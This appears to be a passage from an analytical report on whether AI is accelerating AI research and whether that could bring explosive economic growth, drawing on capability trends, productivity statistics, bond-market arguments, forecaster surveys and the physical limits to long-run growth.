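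METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "about twice as fast" for well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI is therefore adding about 80% of the old pace and other causes about 20%.

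Outsiders cannot check that guess, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the public data alone could be read as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change in pace, but the unreleased models rule this out.

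Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up for the year of only 1.15 to 1.3.

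If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If software used to supply between half and two thirds of it, software must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.
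2. Better software comes from labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the speed-up has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelvefold. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers judged their own speed so badly and the calculation depends so much on its second step. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour is enough to double progress. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take about ten times the gain it was then observing, or about fortyfold. These estimates differ eightfold, largely because nobody knows how much limited computing power holds research back. Whitfill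 and Wu got two different answers to that question.

### Does the capability curve bend upwards?

The research group Epoch AI puts the long-run rise in the best score on its index at about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, 20 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154 a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Given the uncertainty in the earlier score alone, the gain could be anywhere from about 16 to 22 points.

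METR's time horizon for software tasks has also been rising faster. Chan and colleagues say it doubled every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says a January 2026 update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by April, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours.

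If the horizon doubled every seven months from its April 2026 level of 16 hours, it would reach about six working weeks by mid-2028. If it doubled every three months, it would reach about four working years by then. A longer horizon does not, however, mean faster work.

Both curves have bent upwards at least once, but estimates of the bend's size and date vary with who measures it and where they look for a break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two estimates that Anthropic made from its own scores in spring 2026.

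| Measure | Where the trend changes | Pace after, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizon, as analysed by Epoch AI | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's scores | Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times |
| Anthropic's scores | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.28 times |
| METR's assessment, Anthropic only | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| METR's assessment, all developers | October 2025 | 1.4 times |

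The 2024 changes came too early for AI researchers to have caused them. Epoch AI notes that they coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. The estimate of 4.28 depends mostly on one jump of about eight points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview may simply have been a larger model trained with more computing power, in which case the faster pace may not last.

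Spending explains much of the underlying trend. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that each point on Epoch's index takes about 17% more effective computing power (computing power multiplied by software efficiency). At that rate, the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training computing power would add 9 to 10 points a year, and the threefold yearly gain in efficiency would add another 7. The total is slightly more than the 14 points observed, but these figures suggest that more than half of the rise came from bigger training runs. If training runs stopped growing and software kept improving at its usual rate, progress on the index would fall to about half its recent pace.

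Companies can pay for bigger runs as long as their revenue or investment keeps growing. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rises, even if neither company starts growing faster.

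High scores also don't guarantee that AI can do a researcher's job. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of the six, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

### Evidence before full automation

Anthropic's staff and computing power are still growing, so a doubled pace of progress is not yet a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the threshold for progress to accelerate without that growth is a 15% gain in research productivity per point on Epoch's index. The gain so far is 9% per point. The newer reports from Anthropic's staff imply a larger gain, but it is still below the threshold even if the reports are accurate. If productivity has risen twelvefold between Claude 3.7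 Sonnet and a model like Fable 5.2, which are at least 20 points apart, the gain is at most 13% per point.

The next year of data should be more informative than the last. If the feedback is weak, AI won't keep up as ideas get harder to find, and the pace will drift back towards the old trend unless companies buy computing power faster. If the pace stays doubled while staff and computing power grow as before, AI's contribution must be rising. A further rise in the pace would be stronger evidence of this, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent one within the year.

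Even then, the data would come from teams in which people still do the work that AI does worst, so they could not show how long the last of that work will take to automate, or whether r will stay high when a thousand times as many AI researchers share the same chips. Companies could reduce the uncertainty about the second question now by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months, but it has not disclosed the share itself.

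## Economic indicators, markets and forecasts

An economic explosion would show up outside the AI companies too, first in the prices that investors pay and later in official statistics.

### Nordhaus's tests

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for such signs in US data. He counts economic growth of more than 20% a year as a singularity. His model has two inputs: labour, which grows slowly or not at all, and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves quickly. People also need things that information can't provide, such as food, so the outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution from the task models, which here measures how easily information can replace everything else.

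If σ is below 1, better computers eventually stop mattering to growth. If it is above 1, firms keep shifting towards information capital, which takes a rising share of income. The economy can produce more of this capital but not more labour, so growth accelerates without limit. In one simulation, the number of workers stays constant, information capital improves by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. Growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and exceeds the plotted range after about 70 years.

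The model suggests six tests. The table gives the results from an earlier version of the paper, Nordhaus (2017).

| Test | Sign of an approaching singularity | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing labour with capital | σ above 1 | Ambiguous, since σ is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Failed |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Passed, but 80% is due only around 2100 |
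| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Failed |
| Information's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Passed, but more than a century away |
| Hidden productivity gains | Fast growth in industries that use computers | Failed |

Two of the six tests passed, both weakly. The published version also concluded that the singularity is not near. Nordhaus also examined 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. Overall growth would speed up if people spent a growing share of their money on whatever became cheaper fastest. That share instead fell slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1 of a percentage point a year.

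The tests rely on a few decades of data and one particular model. A commenter in the forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepted them as evidence against an early singularity, but would still put the chance of one by 2100 only somewhat below 50% based on such economic arguments. That seems reasonable, because extending a slow trend by a century assumes that nothing will speed it up, which is the point in dispute.

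### The tests on current data

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of the tests every month and adds other measures, such as interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the test of capital relative to output because it is unclear which way the ratio would move. In a fully automated economy, each machine might produce more and more, so the ratio could fall.

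In July 2026, two of the tracker's 12 indicators showed "strong" evidence of a transformation, four showed "mild" evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall. An indicator counts as mild if it is above 80% of the values that would be likely had its trend stopped in 2010, and strong if it is above 95%. Six indicators reached at least mild, more than the two or three we would expect by chance. But an indicator can score well simply by continuing a trend that began before modern AI. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, do this. Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity were all neutral.

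Capital's share has risen further since then. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers received 52.7% of US business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47.3% is what Nordhaus counts as capital's share. At his projected rate of just under half a percentage point a year, that share would reach 80% in about 2096, so the record low for workers hardly changes his date. He also warned that nobody fully understands why capital's share is rising, and that housing and measurement errors may explain part of the rise.

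Productivity is the most important indicator, since it is hard to imagine an economic explosion without faster productivity growth. US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures are erratic (the first estimate for that quarter was 3.6%), and growth over longer periods looks more ordinary.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
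|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2019 to 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth has returned to its post-war average after a weak decade, but the gains are uneven. Over the latest year, output per hour rose 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations but fell 0.1% in manufacturing.

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies entered a "harvest phase", which he sees as the start of larger gains. In his theory, measured productivity follows a J-shaped curve, because companies spend years reorganising around a new technology before the gains appear. *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (Floor Daily, 2026) gives the official average growth for 2025 as 2.1%, which is just below the post-war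 average. Brynjolfsson's theory may still be right, but it is hard to test while the figures are average, because it predicts poor figures before good ones.

Faster growth in output per hour may have causes other than new technology. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes that labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output grew about as fast. New technology could explain this, but so could firms shedding extra staff they had kept through the pandemic. Total factor productivity shows no sign of a boom, since its growth in the FRED series slowed in both 2024 and 2025.

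### The investment boom

Spending on AI has grown far more than productivity has. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and that forecasts put their 2026 spending at roughly double that. Wachter and Wachter argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so the spending shows how large a productivity boom they must expect.

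This investment raises GDP before AI makes anybody more productive, because a new data centre counts as output when it is built. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related capital accounted for about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. The net contribution was probably smaller, since much of the equipment was imported and so does not count towards GDP.

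Investment on this scale is good evidence that well-informed companies expect AI to be very profitable. It is weaker evidence of an economic explosion, because a company can earn a huge return by taking business from competitors or by selling a product that raises national output by only a few percent. A company may also invest mainly because it fears falling behind.

### Why explosive growth should raise interest rates

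Bond markets offer a broader test, since buyers of government bonds need not have a stake in AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that a widespread belief in an approaching explosion would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. In both cases lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer more. A standard formula combines the two effects:

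real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption per person + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, impatience is 1% and consumption grows by 2% a year, the real rate is 3%. If people were instead certain that consumption would grow by 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%. Companies that want to borrow for data centres also push rates up.

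Share prices are harder to interpret than real interest rates, which should rise if investors expect either faster growth or extinction. Faster growth would raise future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, and extinction would make shares worthless.

Chow and colleagues checked whether expected growth has raised real interest rates in the past. They used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and professional forecasts of inflation for 89 countries. Higher long-term real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, and rates rose when forecasters expected more growth. This supports the theory for ordinary changes in growth, but nobody can check it for growth of 30% a year.

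In the original version of the argument, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

### What bond prices imply now

In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year US real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He considered this within the historical range and attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to central banks fighting inflation. He saw no strong sign that investors expect growth above 10% within 20 years, but thought market prices could not show whether growth will reach 5%.

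Even a substantial chance of an explosion would raise long-term interest rates only modestly. Consider a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years. If an explosion or extinction comes well before then, the bond's owner will be enormously rich or dead, and the payment will be worth almost nothing to them. If the chance of this is q, buyers will pay only 1 − q times the normal price, so the bond's yearly interest rate rises by −ln(1 − q)/30.

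| Chance of explosion or extinction well within 30 years | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

We can infer a probability from the actual rate only if we know what the normal rate would be without AI. Halperin's 2.75% is consistent with a 20% chance of explosion or extinction if the normal rate is 2%, but implies no chance if the normal rate is 2.75%. Other causes have moved rates by much more than this difference. In research summarised by Brookings, the underlying real rate in advanced economies fell from more than 7% in the early 1980s to between 0% and 1.2%, partly because ageing populations saved more for retirement. So bond prices are good evidence that most investors are not confident of an explosion by the 2050s, but we cannot use them to distinguish a 5% chance from a 20% one.

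Studying how interest rates move when AI news arrives avoids some of this problem. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* examines US bonds around major model releases in 2023 and 2024, covering 15 releases from five companies, according to MIT Sloan. Yields on long-term government and corporate bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, the opposite of what growing belief in an explosion should cause. The investment firm PIMCO found the same pattern in its own check.

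In a simple economic model, the falls mean that investors lowered their forecasts of growth, or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take AI seriously but doubt that it will bring sustained or widespread growth. However, prices respond to the difference between news and expectations, so a very capable AI model could still lower forecasts if investors had expected an even better one. Fifteen releases in two years are also a small sample, and none involved the much stronger systems of 2026.

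### Objections to the interest-rate argument

The formula assumes that growth makes an extra dollar less valuable, but growth also brings new things to buy. For this reason, Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not one thing. A dollar in 2050 might buy a treatment for ageing that no amount of money can buy today, which would make people want to save more. This objection is strongest for the most dramatic versions of the Singularity, where new products matter more than larger quantities of old ones.

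The argument also depends on savers expecting to share in the growth. Someone who expects AI to take their job while other people get rich has a good reason to save. And people who fear extinction may not borrow to spend more now, because they would have to repay the debt if they were wrong.

Markets could also be mistaken. An investor who expects explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet pays off only when other investors come to agree. If the explosion surprises the rest of the market, the profits come when money is worth much less to the investor, and if AI kills everyone, they never come. Investors therefore have unusually little incentive to correct any mispricing.

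### What experts predict

Most survey questions have been about when AI will match humans, and fewer have been about growth. Most of the earlier results in the table come from a review by Chow and colleagues, and the newer ones come from *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026).

| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 352 AI researchers (published 2018) | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | Median 2061 |
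| 738 AI researchers (2022) | The same | Median about 2059 |
| AI researchers (2023) | When will unaided machines outperform people at every task? | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers and economists (reported 2023) | When will machines reach human-level intelligence? | Medians before 2050 for researchers, after 2070 for economists |
| European economists (2023) | How will AI affect world growth over the next decade? | 64% said it would rise to 4–6%, 36% said no change |
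| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus (April 2026) | When will the first general AI system launch? | Median 2032 |

These answers depend heavily on wording. Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated when machines would be able to take over every human occupation, and their median answer was 2116, 69 years later than their median for machines doing every task better than humans. A machine that does every task better could presumably do every job, so the two forecasts are inconsistent. Respondents also read an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of those who answered thought this argument had at least a roughly even chance of being right.

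The economists were much more cautious. Many of the 64% who chose growth of 4–6% added that they expected a smaller increase than that. Even growth of 6% would be far below the 30% that counts as explosive.

O'Neill and colleagues explain the gap by noting that AI researchers expect machines with general human-level ability, while most economists base their estimates on existing systems. Disagreement about bottlenecks must also account for part of the gap, because the economists Moll and Imas accept rapid progress in AI, yet their baseline for growth is only 4–5%, not an explosion.

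Opinion among economists may be shifting. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement by economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The signatories were self-selected, so the statement cannot show what a typical economist thinks.

### Forecasts whose dates have come

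Forecasters have tended to expect AI's abilities later than they arrived. Between 2020 and 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of a general AI system moved from 2062 to 2032, which cut the expected wait from 42 years to six. AI researchers' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task also moved earlier by about 12 years between 2022 and 2023.

Forecasts of AI-driven growth have instead been too high. Ray Kurzweil is the best-known case. His January 2001 essay on accelerating returns argued that the US economy could safely grow faster than 3.5% a year and that its underlying growth rate would keep rising. From 2002 to 2024, annual US growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021, and the 2021 growth was a rebound from the pandemic. Kurzweil also expected recessions to become shallow and short, but seven years later the United States had its deepest recession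 since the 1930s. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds that his book *The Singularity Is Near* gave no US growth forecast of its own.

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed. He argued that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital products, and estimated that social media alone gives Americans benefits worth more than $1 trillion a year, or about 5% of US GDP at the time. If all of that value had appeared over 15 years, it would have added about 0.3 of a percentage point to annual growth. GDP does miss much of the value of free products, but the amount estimated for social media is much too small to hide explosive growth.

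Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and economist, predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person could do "in our time", but that productivity would rise without greatly accelerating. Nordhaus thinks these predictions conflict, because machines that could do everything should make productivity grow much faster. So far, Simon has been right about growth, but he expected computers to advance faster than they did.

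The next forecast to come due is Elon Musk's, quoted by FAI, that double-digit growth would arrive within 12 to 18 months, or by mid-2027 at the latest. US business output outside farming grew by 2.6% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. FAI also fitted a simple model to recent quarterly GDP growth. A single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10% would be far outside the model's range, but a quarter at 5% would not, so the 4.9% growth in business output in the third quarter is not evidence of a new era of growth.

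### How much weight each kind can bear

Official statistics are strong evidence that explosive growth has not begun, but only weak evidence about whether it will. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the economy would keep failing Nordhaus's productivity test for decades, even on the path where growth later explodes. In a fast explosion, the statistics would quickly become informative, because several quarters of 10% growth without a preceding recession would have no peacetime precedent in the modern United States.

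Interest rates reflect expectations about the more distant future, so a large rise could give warning before output changes. If the 30-year real rate climbed from 2.75% to above 5% without a change in monetary policy or government borrowing, investors would be acting as though explosive growth or extinction were about as likely as not. Today's rate is some evidence against a confident forecast of explosive growth within 20 years, but very little evidence against a one-in-five chance of it.

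Surveys of AI researchers are better evidence about AI's abilities than about economic growth, because the researchers know their own field but have no special knowledge of how economies absorb technology. Economists have that knowledge, but the survey of European economists dates from 2023, before most of the AI progress that would now inform their answers. None of this evidence covers much of the two centuries in the steady path. Even 50-year bonds mature in the 2070s, and we can't infer growth in 2150 from a median forecast of 2047 for human-level machines.

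## How long physics allows steady growth

The laws of physics can limit growth over periods far too long for surveys or bond prices to cover. On the steady path, technology grows tenfold every 200 years, which compounds to 100,000-fold in a thousand years and 10^50-fold in ten thousand. When this growth reaches a physical limit depends on what has to grow along with technology, such as energy, matter or computing power.

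### Energy and waste heat

Rice University's *Global energy demand hits record high, raising new questions for energy policy* puts world energy supply in 2025 at 600 exajoules, an average of 19 trillion watts. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, according to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*. Over the planet's whole surface, that is about 6,400 times the world's energy supply. If energy use grew at the steady path's rate of tenfold every 200 years, it would equal the absorbed sunlight after 200 × log₁₀(6,400), or about 760 years.

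Collecting energy in space would let growth continue for longer. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, the standard value in *IAU 2015 Resolution B3 on Recommended Nominal Conversion Constants* (2015), and energy use would reach that level after about 2,700 years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes the physicist Tom Murphy, who points out that nuclear fusion would not help much because any power source would by then have to outshine the Sun. Capturing the light of all of the Milky Way's roughly 100 billion stars would in theory add another 2,200 years. But most of those stars would be out of reach, because even light crosses less than a twentieth of the galaxy in the combined 4,900 years.

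Heat would become a problem much sooner, since nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much this would warm a planet like the Earth. A warmer planet radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so extra heat raises the temperature until as much energy leaves as arrives:

warming = T × [(1 + Q/S)^(1/4) − 1]

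Here T is the present average temperature of 288 kelvins (15 °C), S is the sunlight absorbed per square metre and Q is the waste heat per square metre. Q is now about 0.04 watts, compared with 2.7 watts of extra heating from greenhouse gases. Balbi and Lingam use two danger thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might collapse ecosystems worldwide, and at an average temperature of about 42 °C the planet could start to lose its water. They find that if a civilisation's energy use grows by about 1% a year, its planet becomes uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of that growth.

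The table applies their equation to growth from today's energy use.

| Limit | Energy use, compared with today | Years on the steady path | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6 °C | 550 times | 550 | 320 |
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 42 °C | 4,600 times | 730 | 430 |
| Energy use equals absorbed sunlight | 6,400 times | 760 | 440 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's output | 20 trillion times | 2,700 | 1,500 |

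The equation uses a single average temperature for the Earth and leaves out changes in the atmosphere, so it probably understates the warming. It also assumes that all the energy we use becomes waste heat. If only a tenth did, the first two dates on the steady path would come just 200 years later.

Solar power adds less heat, because much of the light that panels collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. The extra warming is at most 30% of the power produced and comes from light that the ground would otherwise have reflected. Relying entirely on solar power would delay the first threshold by about a century, but panels on the ground can never supply more energy than the sunlight that reaches them. Further growth would require moving heavy industry into space or shading the Earth from some of its sunlight.

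None of this prevents two centuries of steady growth. If energy use grew tenfold by 2226, its waste heat would warm the Earth by about 0.1 °C. If growth continued at that rate, the warming would reach about 1 °C after 400 years.

Energy use also doesn't have to grow as fast as technology. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) reports that world energy supply rose by 1.7% in 2025, while the economy's energy efficiency improved by 2%. If efficiency kept improving at that pace, an economy growing by 1.16% a year would need slightly less energy each year. But to keep energy use constant through a thousand years of this steady growth, people would have to get 100,000 times as much value from each unit of energy.

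### More economies than atoms

A limit based on matter allows much more time. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates that 2% growth for 8,200 years would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could leave it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. At the steady path's rate, output would reach 10^70 times its present level after 14,000 years, which is also too short to leave the galaxy.

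Karnofsky adapted this argument from Hanson's *Limits To Growth* (2009). If the economy kept doubling every 15 years, as Hanson assumed, then after 10,000 years each atom in the galaxy would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's living standard. On the steady path, each atom would have to support one such person after about 12,000 years.

The main reply is that growth means more value, which need not require more matter or energy. A new song can be worth more than an old one without using more atoms. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2009) imagined a universe that contains one person and a virtual reality machine that simulates whatever this person thinks of. He asked why we shouldn't call such a person infinitely richer than we are.

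### The limits of computing

Virtual worlds need computers, and physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter can do. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculates this limit for a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. Quantum mechanics limits a system with energy E to 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If the computer used all the energy in its mass, E = mc², it could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second on about 10^31 bits.

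Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would be a plasma at about a billion degrees, and he doubts that anyone could build it. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about as much power as the Sun emits. A more realistic limit for a kilogram of ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus, is about 10^40 operations per second.

Lloyd compared his limit with laptops that performed about 10^10 operations per second. If computing power doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would grow from that level to the limit in about 250 years. At the steady path's rate, it would reach the limit for ordinary matter in about 6,000 years and Lloyd's limit in about 8,000.

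Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculate how much computing any civilisation could ever do. They assume that a cosmological constant, a fixed energy in empty space, keeps speeding up the expansion of the universe, so distant galaxies eventually move permanently out of reach. In their best case, self-copying machines spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn matter into radiation and beam it home. The expansion also sets a minimum temperature below which a computer can't cool without using energy, so processing each bit takes a minimum amount of energy. Dividing the energy collected by this minimum gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits processed over the whole future.

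Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation. At the steady pace, growth by a factor of 10^120 would take 24,000 years. But machines would need billions of years to collect the energy for that much growth, so growth would have to slow down long before the 24,000 years are up.

These limits apply to the amount of computing, not directly to its value. Caplan had already argued that nobody needs a simulation to be microscopically accurate. Even a modest computer might therefore produce enormous value, if people could value an experience that highly.

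### Can value keep growing?

Hanson imagines someone living at subsistence who can either take a sure twentyfold rise in income, to today's world average, or gamble on an income 10^140 times subsistence. If satisfaction rises with the square root of income, this person should gamble even if they win only when 69 ten-sided dice all come up 1. Hanson thinks no experience could be good enough to make people accept such odds.

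This argument depends heavily on the assumption that satisfaction rises with the square root of income. If it rises with the logarithm instead, every tenfold gain in income adds the same satisfaction, and the same person should gamble only if the chance of winning is better than about 1 in 108, which is much less absurd. So the economy could grow enormously without making happiness vastly more intense.

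Karnofsky answers the same objection in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. If every atom in the galaxy were a person living a whole year of such seconds, the total value would be about 3 × 10^78 times today's annual world output, and 2% growth would reach it in 9,150 years. (Karnofsky counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this shortens the time by only about a century.) The steady path would get there in about 15,500 years. After that, growth could continue only if people found something even better.

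Karnofsky assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever people value. Official statistics instead compare each year's products with those of the year before. Thousands of years of small improvements could multiply to a factor of 10^70 in those statistics without anyone valuing the last product 10^70 times as much as the first. Measured growth might therefore last longer than growth in what people value.

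Karnofsky accepts that his argument doesn't prove such growth is impossible. His stronger point is that to get so much value out of each atom, people would need to understand what they value and how to arrange matter to produce it. Once they understood that, they would probably rearrange the matter quickly and soon approach the limit. It would be strange for output to keep rising by exactly 2% a year for thousands of years while everything else about life changed.

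A computer with finite memory has only finitely many possible states, so one must be the best. If the matter within reach can also take only finitely many forms, value must have a maximum too, although nobody knows how high it is. The 14,000-year date is therefore only a rough guide to when steady growth would become implausible. The energy limits are much firmer, but they apply only if energy use has to keep rising.

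### Slower growth for longer

Growth could continue more slowly after steady growth ends. If output grew by 0.2% a year, almost three times the growth rate between the years 1 and 1600, it would double about every 350 years. After 25,000 years, roughly the time light takes to reach the nearest other galaxy, output would be about 5 × 10^21 times its present level. The steady path would reach that level in about 4,300 years.

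This would require far less from each atom. If people could use the whole Milky Way, they would have about 2 × 10^21 kilograms of matter, or a fortieth of the Moon's mass, for each economy the size of today's. They could not reach all of the galaxy in 25,000 years, but even a small part of it would provide far more than one atom per economy.

Growth would eventually have to slow further. If people expanded at a constant speed and could not get more value out of each atom, output could grow no faster than the volume of space they had reached, which increases with the cube of time. At that pace, the growth rate after t years would be 3/t, or about 0.01% a year after 25,000 years. Output could keep rising for billions of years, but its percentage growth rate would approach zero.

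Growth of 0.2% a year would hardly resemble the steady path, since it would bring a 49% rise over two centuries instead of a tenfold one. But it would still allow many large changes over thousands of years, without either an explosion or stagnation.

### What the limits imply about an explosion

Growth at the steady path's rate is physically possible for several centuries, but not for many millennia unless value can keep rising almost without limit from a fixed amount of matter and energy. Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to 2% annual growth to argue that the present is unusual. If growth this fast can last only another 82 centuries or so, this century is probably among the 80 or so fastest-growing in history, past and future.

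Karnofsky lists stagnation, explosion and collapse as the main alternatives to constant growth, and doesn't think gradual stagnation is the most likely. He expects growth to accelerate because of the long historical record, but that record may show only a few separate jumps in growth. The physical limits don't support his expectation, because they show only that fast growth must end. An explosion would reach those limits sooner. By his calculation, an economy that doubled every year could continue for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most 20.

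Physical limits weaken one argument against an explosion, which is that constant growth is normal and only a departure from it needs explaining. Growth has to depart from a constant rate at some point, but it could do so by slowing down. Magnus Vinding's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates this with a model in which world growth peaked around 1965 and then falls about as gradually as it rose. The growth rate is 1% in 2082, 0.5% in 2162 and 0.25% in 2372. World output still grows eightfold between 2012 and 2162, compared with 5.6-fold at a steady 1.16% a year. Someone comparing only the totals in 2162 might therefore miss that growth had slowed to less than half the steady rate.

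## How strange the future becomes on each path

A future can be strange because it is very different from our world, because a great deal changes within one lifetime, or because nobody foresaw the changes. These need not go together, since a world that changes slowly for a thousand years can become unrecognisable without ever shocking anyone.

The table compares the steady path with two simple versions of an explosion. In one, technology advances at ten times the steady pace for ten years and then returns to the steady pace. In the other, the tenfold pace continues. Levels of technology are relative to today's, which is set to 1.

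| Years from now | Steady path | One fast decade, then the steady pace | Ten times the steady pace throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.26 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 80 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 10 | 28 | 10 billion |
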